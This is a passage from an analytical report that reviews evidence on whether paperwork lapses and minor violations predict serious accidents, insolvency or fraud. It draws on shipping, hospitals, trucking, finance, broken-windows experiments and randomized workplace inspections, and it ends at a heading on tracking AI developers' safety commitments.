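Surprisingly, the relationship is strongest for the worst accidents. Total losses are rare, so the sixfold figure is probably the least precise of the four. Underreporting may also explain part of the pattern, because a crew can hide a minor collision from the authorities more easily than a sinking. If careless crews report fewer of their small accidents, the link between deficiencies and small accidents will look weaker than it is.

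Even with a sixfold difference in risk, almost every warning is a false alarm. Suppose one ship in 1,000 is lost each year, roughly the rate for large ships in the early 2010s, and half of all ships have above-average scores. About one in 580 of those ships would be lost each year, compared with one in 3,500 of the others. An overseer could reasonably inspect the higher-scoring ships more often, but more than 99.8% of them would not be lost that year.

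Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff have also studied port inspections, but they measured later deficiencies and detentions rather than accidents. In *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections* (2009), they analysed 26,515 inspections around the Indian Ocean from 2002 to 2006 to find out what explained detentions. The ship's age accounted for about 40% of what their model explained, the organization that had certified the ship for about 31%, and the place of inspection for 17%. Differences between ships' detention records therefore partly reflect where the ships were inspected and by whom.

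### Hospitals

The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, used to combine about 150 measures into a risk score for each hospital trust, an organization that runs one or more public hospitals. The measures included death rates, infections and staff surveys, so the score covered much more than procedural lapses. The commission sorted trusts into six bands by score and used the bands to decide which trusts to inspect first.

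In *Intelligent Monitoring?* (2017), Alex Griffiths and colleagues compared the scores with the ratings that inspectors later gave, and found that the scores could not predict the ratings. When they counted the three riskiest bands as a warning of poor care, the warning was right for 47.6% of trusts, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

The score did somewhat better at finding the worst trusts. Inspectors rated 13 trusts "inadequate", and six of these had been in the riskiest band. The published accuracy figures imply 103 trusts in all, with 27 in that band, so 21 of the 27, or 78%, were not inadequate. Inadequate trusts were about twice as likely as the others to have been in the riskiest band (a likelihood ratio of about 2). This difference may well be due to chance, since only 13 trusts were inadequate and the statistical tests found no significant relationship.

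The commission had published the scores, so inspectors could have known them before their visits. That should have made the ratings agree with the scores more often, which makes the result more discouraging. But the study doesn't test whether the scores predicted harm to patients. If the inspectors' ratings were unreliable, even an accurate score would have failed to predict them.

Deaths are a better measure of harm, and a study of American hospitals used them. To receive payment from Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, a hospital must pass an inspection. It can pay a private accreditor, most often the Joint Commission, or use state inspectors. Miranda Lam and colleagues compared the two groups of hospitals in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018), in the BMJ. Their data covered 4,400 hospitals, 3,337 of them accredited, and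 more than four million patients aged 65 or over.

| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Died, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Died, 6 surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmitted, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmitted, surgical conditions | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions met the researchers' preset standard for statistical significance. Patients gave the state-inspected hospitals slightly better reviews, averaging 3.4 stars against 3.2. Accreditation is little help in choosing a hospital, since of 1,000 older medical patients, 898 would be alive after a month at an accredited hospital and 894 at a state-inspected one.

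The study by Lam and colleagues is only indirect evidence about lapses. Every hospital in it was inspected in some way, and a hospital without accreditation has not necessarily failed an inspection. The study compared two kinds of inspector. It would be more useful to compare hospitals where the same inspectors found many lapses with hospitals where they found few. Most deaths among older patients are also unrelated to hospital errors, so even a large difference in safety might have only a small effect on the death rate.

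### Inspectors look where they expect trouble

Regulators target certain ships and trucks for inspection. Under the rules that European and Canadian ports have used since 2011, a high-risk ship is due for inspection every five to six months, while a low-risk ship can go two or three years between inspections. Past deficiencies and detentions count toward a ship's risk, so one bad inspection can lead to more inspections, which find more deficiencies.

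Extra inspections can make lapses look like a warning sign when they are not. Suppose every ship, whatever its age, has a 30% chance of being cited for a deficiency at each inspection. Inspectors visit 200 old ships four times a year and 800 newer ships once. After a year, 76% of the old ships and 30% of the newer ones will have a deficiency on record. Now suppose 5% of old ships and 1% of newer ones have an accident the following year. The accident rate will be 2.6% for ships with a deficiency on record and 1.3% for the rest. Deficiencies will appear to double the risk, although old ships were no more likely than newer ones to be cited at any given inspection.

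Researchers can correct for this by comparing ships of the same age, or by dividing the number of lapses by the number of inspections, as the trucking score does in most of its categories. But dividing by inspections doesn't help if inspectors stop the trucks that look worst, because a carrier with a few shabby trucks will then have a higher recorded violation rate than its fleet's true rate. The National Academies panel worried about this bias but could not measure it. The panel also cites trucking-industry research which found that many inspections with no violations never reach the federal database, which inflates violation rates further. GAO notes that inspectors in some states cite certain violations more often than inspectors elsewhere, so two equally safe carriers can get different scores because of where they drive.

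Selective inspection can also hide a real relationship. If officials board only ships that already look dangerous, a ship that passes may still be risky because of whatever made them suspicious, such as its age or owner. The ships that pass will then have more accidents than typical ships, so failing an inspection will seem to predict accidents less well than it does. Randomly choosing whom to inspect would avoid both problems, and some researchers have studied inspections that regulators assigned this way.

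### What firms do after a citation

Enforcement can also reduce the danger that violations indicate, as it may have done in the mines. Suppose carriers with many violations would normally crash three times as often as others, but a warning letter halves their crashes. A researcher would then find them crashing only 1.5 times as often. The agency sent about 41,000 warning letters in the 2011 fiscal year, and most of that year overlapped with the period when GAO was counting crashes. If the letters reduced crashes, the score was better at identifying dangerous carriers than the table of results suggests.

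It is hard to tell whether the agency's letters prevented crashes. The agency estimated that its 2011 letters prevented 4,232, but it assumed that they caused the whole decline in crashes among the carriers that received them. The effect of its investigations is also hard to judge. Among 15,925 carriers that it investigated in 2012, the violation rate fell from 1.24 in the year before to 1.06 in the year after. The National Academies point out that some of this drop may be a chance return to normal after a bad year, as with the mines.

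Cariou, Mejia and Wolff found a larger drop for ships in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (2008). Using 4,080 observations from Swedish records between 1996 and 2001, they estimated that an inspection reduced the number of deficiencies at the next one by about 63%. This drop too may be partly chance, and crews may be repairing only what the inspector wrote down.

Fan, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Safety regulation enforcement and production safety*, tested that possibility for American factories. They used records from OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, to follow 2,965 publicly traded manufacturers from 2000 to 2014. Only 694 of the firms had any violations, with 4,474 in total. The researchers separated repeat violations, in which a firm breaks a clause OSHA has already cited it for, from violations of other clauses.

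Each past violation was associated with 7% fewer repeat violations the next year but 3% more violations of other clauses. Because repeat violations were only about 3% of the total, total violations still rose by 2%. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that firms make quick fixes to satisfy the inspector without improving safety more widely. For example, a firm cited for storing chemicals badly might write a storage procedure but not train anyone to use it.

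Past violations seem to predict later ones less strongly when fines are larger. The link was about half as strong when a firm's average past fine was one standard deviation higher. Among firms with a safety-management certificate called OHSAS 18001, those with more past violations had fewer later ones. Because certification is voluntary, though, these firms may already have been more willing to learn from a citation.

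The results are also consistent with the common-cause explanation, since we would expect a badly managed firm to keep breaking new rules even if it fixes each violation an inspector finds. If that explanation is right, a citation for breaking one rule is modest evidence that the firm will break others.

But inspections could produce the same pattern. Employee complaints prompted about 22% of OSHA's visits in 2019, and workers who have seen one complaint succeed may be more willing to make another. The researchers adjusted for the number of inspections each year but not for how thorough they were, and an inspector who knows a firm's history may look harder. The study also counts violations rather than injuries, so it doesn't show whether workers were more likely to get hurt at the firms that kept breaking new rules.

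## Whether late and missing documents predict failure by themselves

Inspection records mostly mix paperwork lapses with physical hazards such as bad brakes, so they can't show whether paperwork lapses predict failure by themselves. A late form doesn't disable any safeguard, which makes late forms a hard test of the common-cause explanation. Much of the best evidence comes from finance, where companies have to file accounts by a fixed date and the date of each filing is recorded.

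### Late accounts at small British firms

*The value of non-financial information in small and medium-sized enterprise risk management* (Altman, Sabato and Wilson, 2010) used 5.8 million sets of accounts from unlisted British companies between 2000 and 2007. At the time, these companies had ten months after the end of their financial year to file their accounts. In the sample, 66,833 companies failed by going into liquidation, administration or receivership, a base rate of about 1.2%.

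The researchers started with financial ratios, such as cash as a share of assets. They then added other facts, including court judgments for unpaid debts, auditors' doubts about the company, and the number of days by which it missed the filing limit. For companies that filed full accounts, lateness entered the model like this:

log odds of failure = (everything else) + 0.078 × log(days late)

For companies that filed shortened accounts, the figure was 0.095. If the logarithm is the natural one and punctual companies count as zero, filing a month late raises the odds of failure by 30% for companies with full accounts and 38% for those with shortened accounts. Filing a year late raises them by 59% and 75%. A company with a 1.2% chance of failing would have a chance of about 1.6% after a month's delay. An auditor's warning that a company with full accounts might not survive was a much stronger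 predictor, multiplying the odds of failure by 2.8.

These effects of lateness are adjusted for everything else in the model. A rough calculation from the study's averages suggests that, without the adjustment, a month's delay was associated with about twice the odds of failure. So a lender who has already read the accounts and checked the court records knows most, but not all, of what the delay would indicate.

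Altman and colleagues tested the models on later companies to see what the extra facts added to the ratios. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen failed company than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5. The extra facts raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.76 for companies with full accounts and from 0.71 to 0.75 for the others. Lateness was one of more than a dozen additions, and the researchers did not report its share of the improvement.

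Even the complete model mostly gives false alarms. In the test on companies with full accounts, it correctly classified 76% of the 1,017 that failed and 73% of the 236,137 that survived. It would therefore have flagged about 64,500 companies, of which about 770 (1.2%) failed.

The study avoids outcome selection because it includes companies that survived and uses filing dates from before the failures. Its main weakness as a test of early warning is that it uses the last accounts each failed company filed in the year before insolvency. Many of these companies may already have been running out of money when they filed late. Lateness would then be a symptom of a failure in progress, which is useful to a lender but less impressive than spotting a weakness years ahead. The study may also miss the worst paperwork lapse, since a company that stopped filing has no filing date for its final accounts.

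### Public companies that ask for more time

American public companies that can't file a report on time have to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Missing SEC Filing Deadlines Affects a Company’s Stock Value* explains that a timely notice gives the company five more days for a quarterly report and 15 for an annual one. The company has to explain the delay and state whether it expects to meet the new deadline. If it files by then, the SEC treats the report as on time.

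The accounting professors Eli Bartov and Yaniv Konchitchki studied 2,115 companies that gave such a notice for the first time between 2000 and 2008. Of these, 87% promised to file within the extra time, but 36% of those that promised failed to do so, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2017). Within two years, 16.2% of the late filers had stopped trading on their stock exchange for reasons other than a merger, compared with 6.9% of public companies generally.

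Companies that gave notice of a late report were therefore more than twice as likely as usual to leave the exchange in this way, though about 84% did not. Some of the difference comes from the penalties for lateness. An exchange can remove a company that still hasn't filed, usually after about six months, and a company that misses the extended deadline also can't use a quick method of selling new shares for at least a year. So a late report may help cause a company's exit as well as predict it. A fairer test would count only bankruptcies or leave out companies removed for not filing.

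Investors reacted before they knew any of this. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that share prices fell by 2.93% in the five days after notice of a late quarterly report. The reaction was especially bad when accounting problems caused the delay. NYU Stern explains that investors assumed these problems must be severe, because a quarterly report contains less than an annual one and needs no audit. Anthropic's critic made the same argument about easy tasks. It seems reasonable here, and prices kept falling after the first reaction, so investors do not appear to have overreacted.

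### Disorder and concealment

A company may file late because its records are disorganized, or because they are in good order but contain bad news. Altman and colleagues suggest that a company may delay deliberately to hide unfavourable figures, that financial trouble may slow its work, or that its directors and auditors may disagree about its financial position.

How much an overseer can infer from a late document depends on whether companies are late through disorder or hold back bad results on purpose. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have bad results, and one company in ten is late through disorder, regardless of its results. Then 10 of the 100 late companies have bad results, the same 10% as among all companies. If 30 of the other 90 companies with bad results hold them back on purpose, then 40 of the 130 late companies, or 31%, have bad results.

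Once a late document arrives, the overseer can read it and no longer needs to guess from the delay whether the company was hiding something. But the delay is still evidence that the company is disorganized, even if the document's contents are excellent.

American filings contain evidence of both. *Did Accelerated Filing Requirements and Sox Section 404 Affect the Timeliness of 10-K Filings?*, by Impink, Lubberink and colleagues, covers 1,178 companies that reported a material weakness in their internal controls, the checks meant to keep their accounts accurate, between 2004 and 2006. Of these, 600, or about half, filed their annual reports late. That fits disorder, since a company with poor controls has trouble finishing its accounts. It also fits the common-cause explanation fairly well, although the weakness and the late document both concern the accounts. The figure shows how often companies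 with weak controls file late. An overseer needs to know how often companies that file late have weak controls, which also depends on how many companies with good controls file late.

Impink and colleagues also found that share prices fell further when managers gave no meaningful reason for a delay, which they regard as consistent with managers withholding bad news. When a company did blame weak controls, its shares fell by 1.35% relative to what investors normally expected. Among companies with weak controls, the later annual report lowered share prices less if a late notice had come first, so investors had probably guessed part of the bad news from the notice.

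Some companies have concealed why their filings were late, and an overseer who accepted their explanations would have mistaken concealment for disorder. According to the law firm Olshan, the SEC charged eight companies in April 2021 over late-filing notices that left out the full reason for the delay, which was that they were restating or correcting earlier accounts.

Vague excuses for late filings are too common to prove concealment, though. According to Audit Analytics' *Accounting-Related NT Filings*, companies most often say, in effect, that they ran out of time, or give no real reason. Accounting problems are the second most common explanation.

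An overseer could look at which documents are late to help tell disorganization from concealment. A disorganized company should be late with good news as well as bad, while a company that conceals things should be late mainly with documents that would embarrass it. For example, an AI developer that releases a model without its system card might be short of staff or might dislike the test results, and it would help to know whether it publishes more flattering documents on time. The overseer could also ask for a new date. Missing that one too is a worse sign, but a disorganized company and a secretive one can both miss it.

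### What investment advisers disclose

Investment advisers in the United States have to complete an SEC form that describes their business and any past legal or regulatory violations. *Predicting fraud by investment managers* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2012) tested whether the answers could predict which firms would commit fraud. An investor who excluded the 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29% of the fraud cases and over 40% of the dollar losses.

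Because fraud is rare, nearly all the firms in that 5% were honest, or at least not caught. The false-positive rate, the share of honest firms the model flags, must therefore be a little under 5%. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 6, far better than the trucking safety score's. The flagged firms had 5.8 times the average rate of fraud, so if 1% of all advisers committed fraud, 5.8% of the flagged ones would, and the other 94% would be false alarms. An investor could still avoid every flagged firm and lose very little, because there are thousands of other advisers to choose from.

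Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) found that the model also predicted frauds discovered after it was published, so it could not have been fitted to them.

This is weaker evidence about paperwork lapses than it appears, because the model uses what firms wrote on the form, not whether they sent it late. Some answers disclose conflicts of interest, such as an adviser trading with its own clients. These give a firm an opportunity to cheat, but they aren't lapses, and the firm may have followed every rule. Other answers disclose past violations by the firm or its staff, which could be much worse than a late form. The 29% comes from violations, conflicts and facts about outside monitoring together, so it can't be attributed to past violations alone.

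Researchers can count only discovered frauds, and regulators may watch firms with past violations more closely. If so, some of the model's success comes from predicting which firms regulators watch.

Dimmock and colleagues found that fraud by a rogue employee was easier to predict than fraud by a whole firm, although both were predictable to some extent. One plausible reason is that a firm with one dishonest employee may still fill in the form honestly and disclose that it has had trouble supervising people. Owners who commit fraud also write the answers, so they can conceal problems. If so, the form is more useful for detecting disorder than concealment.

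### Logbooks and truck crashes

The American Transportation Research Institute, a trucking-industry research group, has tested whether paperwork lapses predict crashes. The latest edition of its *Predicting Truck Crash Involvement* (Markus and Murray, 2022) follows individual drivers, whereas the federal safety score follows companies. The researchers took 237,500 drivers who had a roadside inspection in 2017 and checked which of them crashed in 2018.

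| Violation in 2017 | Drivers with it | Share who crashed in 2018 | Share of other drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to yield | 226 | 12.4% | 5.2% |
| Reckless driving | 95 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Disqualified driver | 2,342 | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| False or missing logbook | 24,526 | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Speeding | 20,319 | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| Vehicle size or weight | 26,155 | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Medical certificate | 4,683 | 3.7% | 5.2% |

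Drivers with a logbook violation were 49% more likely to crash than drivers without one, about the same increase as for speeding. Reckless drivers were 104% more likely to crash, but only ten of the 95 did, and with five fewer crashes the group's crash rate would have been about average. The likelihood ratios are about 2.2 for reckless driving and 1.45 for a logbook violation.

Logbook violations are a weaker predictor of crashes than reckless driving violations, but they are much more common among drivers who crash. Of the 12,251 drivers who crashed, 1,795 had a logbook violation the year before, and only ten had one for reckless driving. However, an overseer who flagged every driver with a logbook violation would be wrong about 93% of the time.

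The two document violations have opposite relationships with crashes. Drivers with a medical-certificate violation crashed less often than others, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance. A missing certificate therefore wasn't a sign of a generally careless driver, although the common-cause explanation predicts that it would be. Many of these drivers may work locally and drive fewer miles, like the companies with untidy driver files that had fewer crashes per vehicle. The study doesn't adjust for miles, so this is a guess.

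Differences in mileage could also make a bad logbook look more dangerous than it is. Someone who drives every day passes more inspectors and more traffic than someone who drives twice a week, and so has more chances to receive a violation and to crash.

A logbook is also closer to a safeguard than most documents are, because it records working hours so that inspectors can stop tired drivers. A driver who falsifies it is probably hiding illegal hours, and the resulting fatigue can directly cause a crash. A driver who hasn't filled it in may only be disorganized. Markus and Murray combine false and missing logs in their crash figures, but their count of all violations in 2017 and 2018 includes 41,750 for missing or outdated logs and 20,645 for false ones.

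Suppose the drivers with logbook violations divide in the same proportion, and those with missing logs are no more dangerous than anyone else. The drivers with false logs would then need a crash rate of about 12% to produce the overall figure, making them as dangerous as the drivers who failed to yield. This is possible, but it seems more likely that the drivers with missing logs are also somewhat more dangerous.

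In a model that considered all the violations, convictions and past crashes together, a logbook violation raised the odds of a crash by only 16%, compared with 26% for speeding and 48% for a past crash. The final model did not include reckless driving. As with late accounts in Britain, an overseer could get most of the same warning by checking other things. The model also has a separate category for breaking the rules on driving hours, which probably accounts for some of the effect of the false logs.

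The sampling method may have biased all these figures. The researchers started with drivers whom inspectors stopped in early 2019 and then looked back at the previous two years. A driver who died in a 2018 crash, or lost the job because of one, could not be in the sample. The most dangerous drivers are therefore the most likely to be missing, and the true crash rates are probably higher.

The relationship may also have changed since the study. Devices that record driving hours automatically were replacing paper logs at the time, and violations for missing or outdated logs had fallen by 32% since the previous edition. Markus and Murray cite research from the University of Arkansas in which companies with one truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules but 26% more for unsafe driving. Drivers may have been rushing to finish before the device showed their time was up.

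### From insolvency to explosions

In the financial studies, the late document describes the thing that fails, since accounts report on a company's money and insolvency means running out of it. The equivalent at a refinery would be a late report on the pressure vessels predicting a pressure vessel failure. Late accounts can therefore predict insolvency even if each hazard is entirely separate, so these studies are a much easier test for the common-cause explanation to pass than they appear to be.

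Late accounts could still be linked to accidents, because a company that can't pay its accountants may not be able to pay for maintenance either. However, none of the financial studies counted accidents, and looking for companies short of money would miss some dangerous sites, such as BP's Texas City refinery, which exploded when BP was hugely profitable.

Results on fraud have a different limitation, because fraud is deliberate and a person who has cheated once may well cheat again. Nobody at Texas City overfilled the tower intending to cause an explosion. Concealment does predict physical danger when the hidden fact is itself a hazard, since hiding a hazard usually leaves it in place. At Upper Big Branch, the company kept known hazards out of the official record book, and they remained in the mine. But the cracks that Tokyo Electric hid played no part in the accident that the tsunami caused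 at Fukushima.

The size of the effect matters too. A month's delay raised the odds of failure by 30% for the British companies with full accounts. If a late report raised a site's odds of a serious accident by as much, a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would become 1.3 in 1,000. Few overseers would act differently because of that, and serious accidents are too rare for such a small effect to be measured reliably.

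The trucking study covers physical accidents, but only about 2% of its drivers' crashes were fatal, and two-thirds involved no reported injury, only a vehicle that needed towing. Truck drivers are also unusual because they both fill in the log and drive the truck. At a refinery, the clerk who sends a report late doesn't operate the valves, so a late report is a warning about the operators only if the same weakness affects both them and the clerk.

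## Experiments on small breaches and on enforcement

Mines and trucking companies are not randomly assigned to break rules, so those that do may differ from the others in many ways. Experiments can avoid this problem because the researcher arranges the small breach and watches what people do next. Other researchers have tested enforcement by comparing places where officials enforced small rules with places where they did not.

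### From small lies to large ones

In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues gave people several chances to cheat for money. The reward for cheating rose in steps for some people and jumped to the highest level all at once for others. People who reached the highest reward in steps cheated more than those who reached it all at once. The researchers attribute this to moral disengagement, the excuses people make so that they can do wrong without feeling guilty. In one experiment they prevented cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just beforehand, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*.

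Other experiments found the opposite. In *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, Jacobs describes four in which people were more likely to commit serious corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they could work up to it. One possible reason is that people have to justify a large bribe only once, but a series of small ones repeatedly. If sudden jumps are common, a record free of small breaches is only weak evidence that a serious one won't happen.

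The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues measured how lies grow with repetition. Their 55 participants looked at pictures of jars of pennies and advised a partner on how much money each jar held. In rounds where participants could earn more by exaggerating, their exaggerations grew over 60 guesses. In a second experiment, with 25 people, lies that benefited only the partner started at a similar size but did not grow significantly, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the growth in the first experiment.

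Brain scans of 25 participants suggested that the emotional response to lying weakened with practice. An outside neuroscientist said in Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* that this result needs replication in a larger sample. The growth in lying may also depend on how researchers pay participants. In an exploratory result from the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, dishonesty tended to decline over time. The researchers suggest that their result differed from Sharot's because their participants' pay was based on many rounds, while Sharot's participants were paid based on one round chosen at random.

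Sharot's participants also received no feedback, and nobody caught them. The experiment is therefore most relevant to lapses that no inspector notices.

Even if small lies grow, they may be useless as a warning sign. Suppose everyone in a group starts by telling £1 lies, and half the group later tells £10 lies. Every large lie follows a small one, but the small lies don't help predict who will tell the large ones, so their likelihood ratio is 1.

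### Lucky escapes

Normalization of deviance depends on people treating a lucky escape as evidence that they are safe. Dillon and Tinsley argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008) that managers often do this because they judge a near miss as a success. In one experiment, people operating a simulated Mars rover chose whether to drive on when a storm might damage it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. They already knew the odds of damage, so the earlier luck gave them no good reason to take the risk.

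Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell when people are making this mistake. If a plant runs for 20 years without a leak, its staff have learned something about the pipes. But if they leave an alarm untested for six months and no leak occurs, they have learned almost nothing about whether the alarm works.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hurricanes and deep-water drilling. People took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. An overseer could therefore learn something from how an organization describes a near miss.

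### Graffiti and a five-euro note

In 1982 James Q. Wilson and George Kelling proposed the broken windows theory, that visible disorder, such as litter and graffiti, leads to more serious crime. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, tested part of it on passers-by in the Dutch city of Groningen. They created a minor violation of one rule, then counted how many people broke a different one.

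| Violation that people saw or heard | Rule they could break | Broke it without the violation | Broke it with the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti in an alley | Dropping a flyer | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence despite a sign | Using a closed entrance | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping carts left in a garage | Dropping a flyer | 30% | 58% |
| Illegal firecrackers | Dropping a flyer | 52% | 80% |
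| Graffiti on a mailbox | Stealing a letter with €5 showing | 13% | 27% |
| Litter around a mailbox | Stealing a letter with €5 showing | 13% | 25% |

The researchers argue that seeing a broken rule weakens people's general wish to behave properly, so they become lazier or greedier instead of just copying what they see. If so, lapses could also spread within an organization from one rule to another. For example, staff who see a supervisor ignore the hard-hat rule might skip gas tests.

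The evidence is much weaker for theft than for littering. Nine of 71 people stole the letter when the mailbox was clean, compared with 16 of 60 when there was graffiti and 18 of 72 when there was litter. Keizer and colleagues report a p-value of 0.047 for the litter comparison, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.06. The observers also knew which condition they were watching. A critique of the group's work, *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (2014), highlights a very similar study that did not support the related claim that signs prohibiting littering or graffiti worsen the effect of visible violations.

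Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2014), in *Disorder, Social Capital, and Norm Violation*, repeated two of the experiments in Munich. Littering rose from 35% to 54% when there was already litter on the ground. In the theft experiment, they left letters near mailboxes and used wrecked bicycles to create disorder. Disorder raised the theft rate from 10% to 21% when a letter contained €5, but made no difference when it contained €100.

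The researchers expected this because they think people rely on hints from their surroundings when little is at stake and consider the consequences more carefully when a lot is. If they are right, the effect would be weakest for the decisions that matter most to safety. But each group had only 90 people, so the experiment could have missed a true difference of up to about ten percentage points at €100, nearly as large as the difference at €5.

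The largest replication, *Broken windows revisited* (2017), covered 12,528 people in 84 field experiments across 33 neighborhoods. It found that disorder had a smaller effect than the original experiments suggested, and that the effect varied by neighborhood and person.

### From passers-by to organizations

People in most of these experiments made individual choices with little at stake. Serious failures often happen without anyone intending harm, as at Texas City. The experiments on cheating are therefore most relevant to lapses that someone commits knowingly, such as signing for a check that nobody did, and are weak evidence about accidental ones, such as forgetting a form.

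Organizations also have auditors and second signatures, which might stop a slide that one person would continue alone. But working in a group can also make the problem worse. A new employee who learns a shortcut from colleagues may never have taken the first small step or felt guilty about it. These experiments did not test that situation, which is closer to the drift that Vaughan and Snook described.

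### Policing small offences

Broken windows theory implies that police could reduce serious crime by dealing with minor disorder. In *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, Braga, Schnell and Welsh (2024) reviewed 59 tests of this approach, 12 of them randomized. In 39 tests, police worked with residents and other agencies to solve recurring problems in public places. In the other 20, they mainly increased arrests, stops and court summonses for minor offences.

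The researchers could combine results from 54 tests. Compared with the change in similar areas elsewhere, crime fell by about 21% overall and by 25% where police focused on solving problems. (The review reports reductions of 26% and 33%, but those figures measure how much higher crime was in the comparison areas, after adjusting for earlier differences.) Where police focused on strict enforcement, the estimated reduction was 9% and not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from an 8% increase to a 23% reduction, so strict enforcement may have had a benefit that the tests were too small to detect.

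This suggests that an overseer may do better to correct the conditions behind small breaches than to punish each one. It doesn't show that disorder is a good warning sign. For example, clearing an abandoned building might reduce robberies because robbers had been hiding there, even if abandoned buildings are poor predictors of where robberies happen.

Braga and colleagues also describe a Chicago study in which researchers tested whether disorder was related to serious crime after adjusting for neighborhood differences, including poverty, racial composition and how willing neighbors were to help keep order. Disorder was significantly related to robbery but not to other serious crimes. This is what the common-cause explanation would predict, although critics dispute how the researchers built their model.

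Punishing minor offences can even backfire. Agan, Doleac and Harvey (2021) studied people accused of nonviolent misdemeanors in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, focusing on borderline cases in which one prosecutor might press charges and another might not. Not prosecuting reduced the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by 53%. The effect was largest for people without a criminal record, probably because a first record does lasting harm. This result may not apply to companies, because a fine for a late report is unlikely to do them similar harm.

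### The surgical checklist

Hospitals have tested whether insisting on small steps saves lives. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced it at eight hospitals around the world and compared about 3,700 patients before the change with about 4,000 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%.

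There was no comparison group, though, and these hospitals had agreed to take part and received help with the checklist. Ontario came closer to ordinary enforcement by requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced a checklist.

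| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals worldwide | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, eight hospitals worldwide | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The confidence interval allows for a reduction of up to 20% in the odds of death, which would be worth having, but a benefit as large as the one in the 2009 study looks very unlikely there.

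The Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but some teams may have ticked the boxes without holding the conversations the list is meant to prompt, as staff did at Texas City. Ontario's hospitals also had fewer deaths to begin with, so there was less room for improvement. In a study by Haugen and colleagues (2015), two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist to different surgical departments in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. This suggests that the checklist can reduce complications, but a rule requiring it may not be enough.

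In a Dutch study, van Klei and colleagues (2012) also compared patients by whether staff had completed the checklist. They found that, after adjusting for differences between patients, the odds of dying for those with a completed checklist were less than half the odds for patients treated before the hospital introduced it. Patients with a partial or missing checklist did no better than the earlier patients.

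In that hospital, an incomplete checklist was a warning sign. But surgeons may skip items because a patient is bleeding badly and they have no time, and the emergency would then explain both the incomplete checklist and the death. The researchers adjusted for the urgency of the operation, but such adjustments are rarely perfect. In Ontario, checklist completion would have been little help in comparing hospitals, since nearly all of them reported almost perfect compliance.

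### Inspections at random

California's workplace regulator randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected, all in industries with high injury rates.

Injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign of harm to sales, employment or the firms' survival. The U.S. Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated the evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list the regulator had drawn the workplaces from, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more credible.

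This is fairly good evidence that inspections prevent injuries. It is weaker evidence for enforcing small rules, because an inspector may also find an unguarded machine or frighten a manager into paying more attention. It also doesn't show that lapses predict injuries, because inspections might help just as much at workplaces where inspectors find nothing wrong. To test prediction, researchers could compare randomly inspected workplaces that had many violations with those that had few. Even then, the inspections might hide the relationship, as they may have done in the mines.

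Conversely, lapses can predict injuries at workplaces where enforcement would achieve nothing, such as a firm with no money for repairs.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, examined how well prediction and enforcement work together. They used a federal program that randomly assigned some inspections among workplaces with high injury rates, typically two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction, which implies that a workplace would have had about 27 without an inspection.

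Using machine learning, the researchers then estimated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did if it had chosen the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest predicted number of injuries would have done nearly as well.

The second method can work because the same percentage reduction prevents more injuries at a more dangerous workplace. If an inspection prevents 9% of injuries everywhere, it prevents 4.5 at a workplace that would otherwise have 50, but 0.9 at one that would have 10. The method would fail if the most dangerous workplaces ignored inspectors, and the Upper Big Branch mine exploded despite its many citations.

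These results concern injuries, which are common enough to count. If one site in 1,000 had a serious failure each year and inspections prevented 9% of those failures, an experiment would need more than three million site-years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That could mean following 300,000 sites for over ten years.

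## How AI developers' safety commitments are tracked

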